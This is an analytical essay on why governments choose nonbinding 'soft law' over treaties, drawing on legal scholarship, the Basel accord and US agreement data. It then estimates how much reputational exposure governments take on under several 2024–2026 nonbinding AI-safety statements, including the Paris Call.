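Guzman and Meyer reply that soft law reduces the consequences of breaking a promise for both sides. A state that signs soft law therefore faces less risk from its own obligations but more risk that its partner will not comply. Which effect is larger depends on the case.

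Their more fundamental reply is that a state has thousands of legal commitments, like an investor who holds many different shares. A bad result in one agreement matters little overall, so the state should choose whatever form gives each agreement the highest expected value.

Suppose a state has one treaty, with a 20% chance of breaking it and losing 30. Its average loss is 6, but the standard deviation, a measure of how far the loss typically strays from the average, is 12. With 100 such treaties, the average total loss is 600. If the breaches are independent, the standard deviation is only 120, so the risk falls from twice the average loss to a fifth of it.

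But breaches often have a common cause. A war, a depression or a new government may lead a state to break many promises at once. If the correlation between any two breaches is even 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 120 to nearly 400. Adding more treaties would then do little to reduce the risk further.

Commitments also differ greatly in importance. A state can't offset the failure of a military alliance with the success of 50 fisheries agreements. Guzman answers a version of this objection in *The Cost of Credibility*, where he argues that no tribunal ruling can hurt a state more than ignoring it would. That limits what a state can lose by breaking its own promise, but not what it can lose when a partner breaks one, for example by secretly building missiles.

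A state worried about its partner's missiles, however, has reason to prefer a treaty, because a treaty makes cheating less likely. So even though some risks are very large, risk aversion doesn't work as a general explanation for soft law. Soft law makes both states' promises easier to break, and that is a stronger reply to the risk-aversion explanation than the comparison with an investor.

Risk aversion may still matter to individual leaders. A state has thousands of agreements, but a president may be closely identified with one or two of them and may lose office if one fails. Such a leader could reasonably prefer soft law because its failure is less embarrassing, even if the state would do better with a treaty.

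Guzman adds that cautious states have more precise ways to protect themselves. They can write an escape clause for an economic crisis, for example, and remain firmly bound the rest of the time. This is a good argument when negotiators can foresee what might go wrong, but it is weaker for dangers they haven't thought of.

### Do states choose what is best for them jointly?

Loss avoidance assumes that states maximise the combined value of an agreement and then divide that value among themselves. If they don't, their choice of soft law doesn't show that it was the better option.

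The assumption is easiest to accept when both sides are equally likely to break their promises. Suppose instead that only state A is tempted to cheat in the earlier example. In the 10 futures where only a treaty would stop it from cheating, A gains 15 by cheating and B loses 55, a joint loss of 40. Averaged over all 100 futures, A is better off by 6 under soft law, while B is worse off by 5.5.

Soft law is still jointly better by 0.5, but B will agree to it only if A offers a concession worth at least 5.5. If the effort of arranging that concession outweighs the 0.5 gain, the bargain isn't worth making. The choice may then depend on who has more power. If B is stronger, it could insist on a treaty. If A is stronger, it could insist on soft law even when a treaty would be jointly better. Guzman recognises this problem for dispute clauses, and expects such clauses to be less common when one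 side is much more likely than the other to break the agreement.

This kind of bargaining is also awkward because A may not want to admit how likely it is to cheat. In the same model, a state gains some reputation by accepting a tribunal, because accepting suggests that it expects to comply. Asking for soft law may therefore raise suspicions about a state's intentions. To avoid those suspicions, the state might sign a treaty even if soft law would save both sides money or trouble later.

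Guzman also seems to assume that bargaining is quite easy when states sign an agreement and quite hard after a breach. If states could always bargain easily, they would settle every dispute before it damaged anybody's reputation. A treaty's heavier penalties would then improve the injured state's bargaining position without destroying any value, and states would have no reason to avoid them. Guzman replies that settling a dispute is politically difficult. Voters may see a settlement as surrender, and a government may not want to be seen paying a neighbour for its goodwill. These are plausible reasons to think that bargaining is harder after a breach, when one state has been accused and the two have fewer issues to trade, but the theory needs a large difference between the two stages.

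Money damages pose the most serious difficulty. States that wanted to maximise joint value could agree that a violator must pay its victim, as firms do. They would get more compliance and lose less when a state broke its promise. Yet apart from investment treaties and limited arrangements within the European Union, Guzman knows of almost no agreements that provide for such payments. He suggests that governments may find it politically embarrassing to pay or accept money, or may expect violators to ignore an order to pay, but he admits he has no real explanation.

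Loss avoidance therefore explains why states would choose soft law once they have ruled out money damages, but it doesn't explain why they rule out damages. If political embarrassment is the reason, it may also directly influence the choice between a treaty and soft law. For instance, a government might choose soft law to avoid a vote in its legislature, not because it has compared the expected losses.

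Guzman notes that his theory doesn't require governments to serve their citizens. If leaders instead maximise their own political benefits, the same reasoning applies to what they gain and lose. The result can change, though, because a leader who imposes tariffs in retaliation for a breach may win the support of protected industries even while consumers pay more. The penalty then works more like a transfer between governments, so both have less reason to avoid it. An agreement that is efficient for the leaders who signed it may also be a poor one for their citizens.

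## What else explains the choice of soft law, and how often do states make it?

A government may choose soft law because it is easier to make than a treaty, whatever the consequences of a breach. In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) called informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation. He included everything from oral deals to detailed executive agreements, which American presidents make without the Senate vote a treaty needs. Some executive agreements are legally binding, so his category is wider than soft law. He argued that governments choose informality to avoid ratification or a highly visible national pledge, to act quickly and quietly, and to stay free to revise or abandon the agreement.

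The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 fits his argument well. The Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba, and Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within months. The Americans refused to put that assurance in writing. A treaty would have taken weeks to draft and would then have needed a public vote in the Senate, while the two countries were close to war.

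Lipson's reasons partly overlap with loss avoidance. He thought a treaty makes a promise more credible by staking the nation's reputation on it, so a government that avoids a conspicuous pledge also limits what it could lose. Avoiding ratification is a separate motive. A government may want its promise to be as reliable as possible and still choose soft law because its legislature would reject a treaty.

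Guzman and Meyer think scholars exaggerate how hard ratification is. Authoritarian rulers rarely face a legislature that can stop them, and in a British-style parliament the government normally controls the majority. Even an American president can make a binding agreement with two-thirds of the Senate, with a simple majority in both houses of Congress, or alone. But most commentators think a president can act alone only on certain matters, such as recognising a foreign government or settling claims against one.

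Legislatures aren't the only obstacle to treaties. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, interviewed American officials about why they choose binding or nonbinding agreements. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that many of its foreign partners, including agencies in Canada, Australia and India, can sign only nonbinding agreements on their own authority. Binding ones need approval from higher up in the government, which can take years. All three countries have British-style parliaments, so a friendly majority evidently doesn't make treaties easy for negotiators.

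### Sovereignty, uncertainty and compromise

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave a broader list of reasons in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They thought soft law reduces "sovereignty costs", meaning what a state gives up when it lets others limit its decisions. These costs are highest when an agreement affects national security or a government's relations with its own citizens. Soft law also lets states try out a rule before they know how it will work. And it allows compromise, since a government that would refuse a strict treaty may accept a weaker agreement now and a stricter one later.

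Abbott and Snidal therefore expected more soft law on sensitive subjects and on new or poorly understood problems. Both expectations are reasonable, but evidence for them is hard to separate from evidence for loss avoidance, which also implies soft law where the temptation to break a promise is great or the future is uncertain. They also counted vague treaties as soft law, so part of their argument is about how promises are worded rather than whether they are binding.

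### When any rule will do, and when the rule must change

Two of Guzman and Meyer's other explanations don't depend on a fear of penalties. The first is coordination, which covers what Guzman calls easy games, in which no state gains by breaking the common rule. Their example is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, in which 27 countries inspect ships using common procedures that none of them has much reason to depart from.

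A treaty would work equally well in such a case. Guzman and Meyer admit they have no general theory of which form states will choose, and suggest that small differences decide it, such as the paperwork a binding agreement requires. So coordination explains why soft law is enough, but the reason to prefer it is again that it's easier to make.

Guzman and Meyer's second explanation, delegation, concerns rules that may go out of date. Lipson thought informal agreements were easier to revise. They disagree about formal revision, because any member can block a change that requires everyone's consent, whether or not the agreement is binding. Soft law does make it easier to break the old rule openly in the hope that others will adopt a new one.

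Suppose a new rule would be worth 12 to a leading state and 40 to all the members together, but one member is blocking it to extract a concession. If the leader would lose 5 by openly breaching the existing rule under soft law and 30 under a treaty, it will go ahead only under soft law. If the others then follow, the group gains a net 35. But the smaller loss from a breach also encourages ordinary cheating, and a powerful state may force through a change that leaves the others worse off.

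Guzman and Meyer therefore expect states to choose soft law for this reason under three conditions: states doubt that today's rule will suit them later, they doubt that they could renegotiate it, and one state or a small group can lead the rest to a new rule. The third condition matters because cooperation could collapse if several states each broke the old rule in favour of a different new one.

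Their main example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 45 members followed nonbinding guidelines on nuclear exports. The group formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and its guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a deal to allow such trade without going to the group first. Congress changed American law in December 2006, and the group allowed the trade in September 2008, although several members had criticised the deal.

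This shows that a leading state can change a nonbinding rule by acting first, although the United States still needed the other members to agree. It doesn't show that the members made the guidelines nonbinding to allow such changes, and it seems unlikely that they wanted to make it easier to exempt India.

Guzman and Meyer extend the argument to bodies such as the UN General Assembly in a later chapter, whose abstract appears in International Law Reporter's *Guzman & Meyer* (2014). These bodies work mostly through soft law. Treaties are biased towards existing rules because they bind only states that consent, and Guzman and Meyer see soft law as a way around this bias. Their remaining explanation concerns international tribunals, whose rulings formally bind only the parties to a case but change what every state expects the underlying law to require.

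### Why a pledge can go deeper than a treaty

Kal Raustiala, who co-edited the 1998 book that praised the North Sea declarations, warned against equating "soft" with "weak". In *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), he distinguished an agreement's legal form from its depth and from its arrangements for monitoring and enforcement. Depth is how far an agreement requires a state to change what it would otherwise have done. He called binding agreements contracts and nonbinding ones pledges, and pointed out that either kind can be deep or shallow, with strict monitoring or none.

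A nonbinding pledge may be deeper than a treaty commitment because governments promise more when failure is less serious. Suppose a group of governments would accept a binding 10% cut in a pollutant and fully comply, but would pledge a 30% cut if it weren't binding and get halfway. They would break the pledge but cut pollution by 15%, more than under the treaty. Guzman and Meyer agree, and add that a state should be able to demand stronger terms in exchange for accepting a nonbinding form.

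Raustiala observed that when many countries negotiate over a prominent problem, they usually want a treaty, even a vague one. If pledges can achieve so much, large and ambitious ones should be more common. In *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008), he used this observation to challenge Guzman. Governments take great care over whether an agreement is binding, even though they could adjust the strength of their commitment in other ways, such as through monitoring or wording. If legal form is just another way to sound serious, it's hard to see why they care about it so much.

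Raustiala offered two explanations for the choice, both about domestic politics. A binding agreement often needs a legislature's approval, and campaigners at home may demand a "real" treaty because they think international law works like domestic law. He noted that soft law seems most common on technical subjects, where campaigners are scarce. Guzman and Meyer doubt the second explanation because it requires experienced campaigners to keep making the same mistake about which form works better.

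Guzman replied in Opinio Juris' *Why Isn't There More Soft Law?* that he wasn't sure the pattern existed. Assuming it did, he imagined states that had a vague nonbinding text, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, and wanted a stronger commitment. They could make the text more precise or turn it into a treaty. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which is a vague treaty, suggests that they would rather add legal force than precision. Guzman said he had no satisfying explanation for this preference.

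The reply explains little, because Guzman infers the preference from the same choices that the preference is supposed to explain. But large pledges look less rare now than in 2008. Nearly every country has made a nonbinding emissions pledge under the Paris Agreement, and in 2021 more than 130 countries joined a nonbinding deal on taxing multinational companies.

### The Basel accord

In July 1988 a committee of bank supervisors and central bankers from twelve countries, meeting in Basel, agreed on how much capital an international bank should hold. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The accord set a minimum of 8% of the bank's loans and other assets, weighted by risk, to be reached by the end of 1992. A bank needed 80 of capital for 1,000 lent to companies, 40 for the same amount lent in home mortgages, which counted at half weight, and none for the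 same amount lent to the government of a rich country.

The accord did not legally bind any country, although its rule was precise and demanded real changes. Each government also had a reason to go easy on its own banks while others were strict, because banks with less capital can lend more cheaply. Yet the members wrote the accord into their domestic rules, and over a hundred countries eventually adopted some version of it.

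Coordination explains part of this success. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a joint capital standard, and other countries could see that their banks might soon have to meet it in New York and London anyway. After that, agreeing on a common rule was better than being left out. But countries were still tempted to be lenient at home, so the Basel standard was never fully self-enforcing.

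Delegation fits in some respects. Banking was changing quickly, nobody could be confident that the 1988 weights would suit the next decade, and two leading states had already shown that they could get others to follow them. The committee amended the accord in 1996 and replaced it in 2004, but it made those changes by consensus, not because one member had openly broken the old rule.

Loss avoidance is harder to assess. Markets and foreign regulators could punish an undercapitalised bank whether or not the accord was binding, so a treaty might have deterred few extra breaches. That would be a reason to choose soft law even if the negotiators did not fear a treaty's larger penalties. They also had a more obvious reason. Bank supervisors could put the standard into effect largely through powers they already had, while a treaty would have involved foreign ministries and legislatures, and every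 later revision might have involved them again.

Lipson's account therefore fits Basel best, though Abbott and Snidal's point about uncertainty also helps explain it. The case can't show whether ease of signing or ease of revision mattered more, because the same people wanted both.

### More than 3,000 American agreements

Individual cases like Basel show little about how often governments choose soft law, and until recently nobody had a good count, even for the United States. Bradley and colleagues built two databases. One holds more than 800 joint statements and communiqués, which officials issue after meetings to record what they agreed. The other holds more than 2,400 formal nonbinding agreements, which look much more like treaties and often have numbered articles and withdrawal clauses.

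The formal agreements were hard to find. Bradley and colleagues examined 82 agencies and offices and found substantial online collections at only 11. They filed 23 Freedom of Information Act requests for agreements made between 1989 and 2019, and sued the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security to get answers. The agreements they obtained came from 34 agencies.

Most of the agreements concern routine work. Of the formal agreements, 57% provide for cooperation between regulators and 53% for exchanging information, and many do both. If one side stops sharing information, the other can stop too, and neither loses much. This supports Raustiala's impression that soft law is most common on technical subjects. In most of these agreements, a breach would also do little harm whether the agreement was binding or not, so loss avoidance explains little about the choice between the two forms.

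Some are far more important, including the 2020 agreement with the Taliban on withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

Nonbinding agreements are often worded less clearly than one would expect if states had chosen the legal form deliberately. The State Department advises negotiators to avoid words such as "shall" in nonbinding texts, but 45% of the formal agreements contain "shall". Bradley and colleagues compared agreements that explicitly state they are nonbinding with those that don't.

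| | Explicitly nonbinding | Not explicitly nonbinding |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses "shall"** | 31% | 56% |
| **Has a termination or withdrawal clause** | 84% | 51% |
| **Has a procedure for amendments** | 72% | 49% |
| **Refers to dispute resolution** | 19% | 28% |

In his reply to Raustiala, Guzman remarked that soft law agreements almost never use dispute resolution procedures. About a quarter of these agreements mention dispute resolution, though a mention may mean only that the parties promise to talk. The parties sometimes disagree about whether an agreement is binding. The United States regarded the Iran deal as nonbinding, while Iran insisted that it was binding.

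The number of formal nonbinding agreements in the database rose gradually from 1989 and faster from the late 2000s, while the number of binding agreements declined. Bill Clinton signed an average of 257 binding executive agreements a year, George W. Bush 230 and Barack Obama 148. Bradley and colleagues conclude that nonbinding agreements are starting to overtake binding ones. Older records are harder to find, which exaggerates the growth, but nearly all the officials they interviewed said their agencies were using more nonbinding agreements.

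The true total is certainly much higher. The Defense Department alone identified 6,000 documents that might fall under the request and had handed over only several hundred by May 2023. With so many documents missing, comparisons between subjects are unreliable. Defense accounts for 14% of the formal nonbinding agreements and 25% of the binding ones, which seems to contradict Abbott and Snidal's expectation about sensitive subjects, but the missing documents could easily reverse that result.

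### What American law allows and requires

The US Constitution doesn't mention nonbinding agreements. Bradley and colleagues say the president's authority to make them comes from the general power to conduct diplomacy, and in practice presidents make them on almost any subject. These agreements don't become domestic law. To carry one out, a president has to ask Congress for a new statute or use powers Congress has already granted, as Obama did when he waived sanctions on Iran and wrote new emissions rules.

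Since 1972 the US government has had to report binding executive agreements to Congress, but for fifty years it did not have to report nonbinding ones. Congress changed this with a law passed in December 2022, which took effect in September 2023. The government must now report and publish nonbinding agreements that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on foreign policy, as well as any that the leading members of either party on the two foreign affairs committees request in writing. The law exempts agreements made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

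Researchers can use the exemption to test one of Lipson's explanations. If agencies had been choosing soft law to keep their agreements quiet, those that now have to publish should use it less after September 2023, while exempt agencies should use it as much as before.

### Other countries

Some other governments keep central records of their nonbinding agreements. The Czech Republic and Israel have internal registries, and South Korea's foreign ministry runs a database of agreements between agencies. Most countries with such registries don't publish them, so the evidence from abroad is mostly what officials and scholars told Bradley and colleagues or wrote in earlier surveys. A Mexican scholar reported that 70% of the agreements that now reach the foreign ministry for review are nonbinding. Canada makes hundreds of nonbinding agreements a year. Germany's foreign office said it now uses joint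 declarations for matters it would once have settled by treaty. In a 2019 survey by Canada's treaty department, all eight countries reported that nonbinding agreements were becoming more important. An official from the Netherlands, which was not among the eight, had seen no increase.

Counts of binding agreements can vary depending on which government's records are used. An unpublished study cited by Bradley and colleagues used Mexican records to find more than 300 agreements with the US federal government between 2000 and 2021, which Mexico apparently considered binding. The United States reported only 67 binding agreements with Mexico to Congress, perhaps because it regarded the rest as soft law.

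### Limiting the stakes or avoiding a vote?

Loss avoidance and ratification avoidance both predict plenty of soft law, so its growth is not evidence for one explanation over the other. They make different predictions about which agreements will be soft law.

| | If governments want to limit what a breach would cost | If governments want to avoid ratification |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval is easy, but compliance may fail** | Soft law | Treaty |
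| **Approval is unlikely, but the government expects to comply** | Treaty, or no agreement | Soft law |
| **Countries have different approval procedures** | The choice depends mainly on the subject | Soft law is commoner where approval is harder |

The most prominent American cases support the view that governments choose soft law to avoid ratification. When a congressional committee asked John Kerry, Obama's secretary of state, why the Iran deal was not a treaty, he replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Majorities in both houses voted against the deal. Although it was not a treaty, it had intrusive inspections and a procedure for restoring UN sanctions if Iran cheated, which a government mainly worried about the consequences of a breach is unlikely to have wanted. The Obama administration also insisted that the Paris Agreement say rich countries "should", not "shall", meet their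 emissions targets, so that it could join without asking the Senate.

Routine agreements offer more support for loss avoidance. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency said the agency prefers nonbinding agreements because it often lacks dedicated funding and doesn't want to be bound if its budget is cut. In antitrust, the Justice Department has tended to use nonbinding agreements with China, India and Russia and to keep binding ones for partners it knows well. This would make sense if officials want less at stake where promises are more likely to fail, though they may just want to avoid owing legal help to a government they don't trust.

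Officials also choose treaties when they want a promise to hold. Hathaway's presentation to the Council of Europe, *Nonbinding International Agreements*, lists reputational damage and reciprocal penalties among the reasons to make an agreement binding. George W. Bush first offered Vladimir Putin a nonbinding deal on cutting nuclear weapons, but Putin insisted on a treaty, partly to make sure the United States was firmly committed. These choices make sense only if negotiators believe that a state loses more by breaking a treaty than by breaking a nonbinding agreement. They are some of the best evidence for Guzman's assumption about legal form, although they don't show what violators actually lose.

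Nonbinding agreements have multiplied in Canada and Germany as well as in the United States, so Senate gridlock can't be the whole explanation. In the United States, executive agreements have declined along with treaties, even though many of them need no later vote in Congress. They do need clearance from the State Department, however, and until 2023 nonbinding agreements were exempt from both this clearance and the duty to report. One official at the Federal Trade Commission described the check on a nonbinding text as an exchange of emails in which the State Department might ask to change "shall" to "intend to".

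On this record, avoiding domestic procedure explains more American soft law than limiting the consequences of a breach does, especially if procedure includes paperwork as well as votes. Limiting those consequences appears to be a real but secondary motive, strongest where an agency doubts that it or its partner can deliver. A promise that is soft for domestic reasons is still easier to abandon. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran deal in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to it. Because the United States had never accepted the deal as binding, it could leave without, in its view, breaking a treaty.

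## How much does a nonbinding AI red line expose a government?

Trump could easily leave the Iran nuclear deal, but it was clear what he was leaving because the deal set exact limits and inspectors were checking compliance. Most of the AI statements governments have signed are much vaguer and have no inspectors.

A government's reputational exposure is the expected loss of future cooperation, trade or trust that it accepts by making a promise it might break. Its size depends on the answers to four questions:

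1. Would other governments detect a breach and trace it to the state?
2. Would the text let them call it a breach?
3. Which partners would think less of the state?
4. What later cooperation would that cost it?

A rough formula combines them:

exposure = b × q × c × L

A government's exposure is b × q × c × L, where b is the chance that it breaks its promise, q is the chance that others detect the breach and trace it to the government, and c is the chance that they can then show from the text that it was a breach. L is the cooperation the government would lose, added up over all the partners who would think less of it. If b is 10%, q and c are each 50%, and L is 8, exposure is 0.2. Because the factors multiply, a promise whose breach nobody could detect creates almost no exposure, however much the government's partners matter to it.

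The formula is only an illustration, but it follows Guzman's list of what determines a reputational loss. Publicity and clarity correspond to q and c, while the seriousness of the breach and the reasons for it affect L. The formula leaves out the smaller loss a state suffers when others suspect a breach but can't prove one.

L should include only what a state loses because it made a promise. Suppose a state hands control of its nuclear missiles to a machine, and frightened neighbours withdraw cooperation worth 50. If they would have withdrawn 48 without the promise, the promise accounts for only 2. This distinction matters a lot for AI because the worst breaches would alarm other governments even if no state had promised anything.

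### Which texts prohibit anything?

The closest the United States and China have come to a shared AI red line is a sentence about nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and each government published its own account of the meeting. In the American account, the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

That sentence implies a ban on one identifiable act, letting a machine decide to launch, which the organisers of the Global Call also give as an example of a red line. But the leaders only affirmed a need for human control, without defining it or ruling out AI in the systems that warn of an attack or recommend a response. It's debatable whether an officer who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is in control.

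The United States gave up little by agreeing, because it had already said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for decisions about using nuclear weapons. If it has kept its word since, that may be because it never wanted to do otherwise.

The statement's standing in 2026 is doubtful. Biden left office two months after the meeting. The statement has no expiry date or withdrawal procedure, so a successor can let it fade without an announcement, and it is unclear whether the Trump administration regards it as an American commitment or as Biden's. Xi made the promise himself, so he cannot attribute it to a predecessor. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue held that July, suggests that the relationship has not become easier.

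The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models has many more signatories but prohibits less. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued it in September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the President of the European Commission.

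One sentence in it, "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control," sounds like a red line. But the signatories don't say who has to ensure this or what would count as losing control, so it is hard to see how any one of them could break it. Elsewhere they mostly ask others to act. They call for companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems reach certain capabilities.

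A government that signed a nonbinding AI red line and then did nothing would look insincere, but other governments would struggle to name a specific promise it had broken. The strongest charge would be hypocrisy, for instance if its own agencies released a powerful model without the testing it had demanded of companies.

The Bridgetown Call to Action is an even weaker constraint. It came out of an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted on 23 November 2026, attended by more than 250 delegates from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to Tan Huiting's Chinese-language report for Xinhua (2026). The summit urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres also called on UN members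 at the close of the summit to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wanted it to cover common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models.

A government that ignores these appeals has turned down a request rather than broken its word. Some statements at the summit were stronger, but a nonbinding appeal adds no new duty by supporting another. Guterres called it "absolutely unacceptable" for machines to choose whom to kill, and repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, Xinhua reported. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne thought the summit had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).

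### The Paris Call

In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, by contrast, governments and companies make promises about their own conduct. They signed it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting that French president Emmanuel Macron hosted. The preamble to Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes safe AI as a collective responsibility that no state or company can meet alone. It cites earlier efforts, including the Call for Control and the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The signatories' three commitments come after the preamble.

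Under the first, policy makers, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework will focus on dangerous misuse, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and on loss of human control over a model. The signatories will cooperate through existing networks of evaluators. They also "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which "could encompass" testing methods and results.

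The second commitment concerns responsibility. The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Policy makers "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

Frontier developers have clauses of their own under this commitment, and the verbs vary a lot in strength.

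| What developers do | Operative words | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| **Reveal what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks** | "Commit to disclose" | None |
| **Let qualified outsiders evaluate their models** | Commit to "support" | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing practices |
| **Be able to stop a model, including during training and internal use** | "Commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" | Only for operations "within their control" |
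| **Deal with people who strip the safeguards out of a model** | "Acknowledge the risk" | While preserving the benefits of models that anyone can download |
| **Manage risk continuously, watch for new capabilities, test their own models aggressively and protect internal researchers** | "Recognize the importance" | None, but also no promise to do it |
| **Set up clear internal governance with independent oversight** | "Committed to working on" | No deadline |

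The third commitment covers information sharing and early warning. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential, but they only "recognize the value" of better reporting on serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Policy makers do "commit to offer" secure, confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

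None of these clauses names a capability that developers must not build or a use that governments must not permit. The shutdown clause comes closest to a red line, because it implies that nobody should run a frontier model they can't stop. But it applies to developers, so it exposes a government only if that government develops a model itself.

The whistleblower promise exposes governments more directly, because a journalist could find out whether the Netherlands has opened a secure channel and whether an employee who used it lost her job. But the promise has no deadline, so a government without a channel can keep saying it is working on one. The promise to ensure "strict compliance" gives governments more leeway despite its tougher wording, because each country's own authority sets or recognises the standards, and a country with no standards has nothing to comply with.

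It isn't entirely clear who signed on the day. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI. It also names four civil society supporters, among them Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation LawZero. Early press reports followed the six-state list. The Call was open to new signatories, and two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

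The wording also differs slightly. The French and Dutch versions of the preamble list "verification" among the matters on which results are urgent, but the Canadian version does not. A government accused of resisting verification would quote whichever version suited it.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Stanciuc also reported that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), one of the organisers of the Global Call, thinks the declaration is weak. The text supports this view, since it sets no shared limits on risk and no penalty for breaking a commitment.

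Macron defends the Call by arguing that AI already poses risks to collective security and that governments and developers have to act together. He said participants had backed independent public assessments of the most advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). A text with firm risk limits would have taken longer to negotiate and would probably have had fewer signatories.

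CeSIA and Macron could both be right. The Call may lead evaluators in nine countries to start comparing results, even though no government would lose much by ignoring it. The North Sea declarations helped similarly, but ministers had set numerical targets and dates in them, which made backsliding visible.

### Comparing the exposure

The table applies the four questions to each text. The answers are judgements, because no one has yet publicly accused a government of breaking any of these promises.

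| | Biden–Xi statement | Call for Control | Paris Call | Bridgetown Call to Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operative words** | "affirmed the need" | "must remain", "call for", "explore" | "commit", "agree to publish", "recognize" | urges investment; Guterres asks states to "begin discussions" |
| **Does it prohibit anything?** | By implication, a machine's decision to launch | Only loss of human control in general | No, though developers must be able to stop their models | No |
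| **Would others detect a breach?** | Almost certainly not before a launch | Seldom | Sometimes, as with a missing whistleblower channel | There is little to detect |
| **Would the text let them call it a breach?** | Only if no human took part in the decision | Hardly ever | In a few clauses | No |
| **Which partners would think less of the state?** | The other power, and both countries' allies | Other signatories | Other signatories, and the companies that signed | Perhaps governments hoping for investment |
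| **What cooperation would it lose?** | Nuclear talks, though fear would do most of the damage | Influence over a future institution | Trust in its evaluations and incident reports | Very little |

The Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons covers by far the most dangerous act, yet a breach would probably do little damage to the reputation of the government that broke it. Command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, so a breach would be hard to detect. If a rival did learn that a machine controlled the missiles, it would change its own forces out of fear, even if the two leaders had never made the statement.

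The Paris Call exposes governments most, mainly through its less dramatic clauses, because outsiders can check whether a ministry has published its evaluation findings. The reputational loss from publishing late would be small, since it shows only that a government is slow, as most governments are.

The Bridgetown summit could increase exposure under the other texts, even though its own Call creates hardly any. A government can judge another state's AI promises only if it has people who can test models. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 had never taken part in any discussion on AI. If more of them could run their own tests, more governments could notice a breach, and the accused state would find it harder to dismiss the charge as a rival's propaganda.

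A change of leader reduces a government's exposure under all these texts. Macron can't stand again in 2027, so he will be out of office before most of the Paris Call's promises come due. His successor can keep them or treat them as Macron's personal project.

### What does it mean when a government doesn't sign?

A government that expects to want to act against a red line later has a reason not to sign it. Suppose signing brings approval worth 1, and a government that breaks the promise can expect to lose 10. A country with no frontier developers may see only a 2% chance that it will ever want to break the promise. Its exposure, the chance multiplied by the loss, is 0.2, which is less than the approval it gains, so it signs. A country racing to build the most powerful models may see a 40% chance, and it stays out because its exposure is 4.

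If breaking the promise carried no loss, governments would sign and enjoy the approval whether or not they meant to keep it. A refusal therefore suggests that the government sees some drawback to signing. But some of the drawbacks may have nothing to do with reputation abroad. A government may dislike the text, fear that its own courts or legislators will cite it, or not want to help the host succeed.

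A government's absence from one nonbinding AI promise doesn't necessarily mean it opposes such promises. France, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States, China and India were all missing from the Call for Control on 22 September 2026, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Seven weeks later, France hosted the Paris Call, and the Dutch list of its signatories includes Japan and the United Kingdom, so these three governments can't have been opposed to nonbinding AI promises in general. In the week of the Call for Control, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said he wanted to broker a global agreement himself during Britain's G20 presidency, which may be why he didn't hurry to endorse someone else's. Germany, Spain and Singapore signed the Call for Control but were not on the Dutch list for the Paris Call in November.

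The American and Chinese absences are more informative because neither country signed in September or November. Both also have more to gain than Norway or Bahrain from keeping their options open. Bessent was in the Paris discussions, so the United States is unlikely to have overlooked the text. Still, a refusal doesn't show whether a government feared for its reputation, its companies or its freedom to build military systems.

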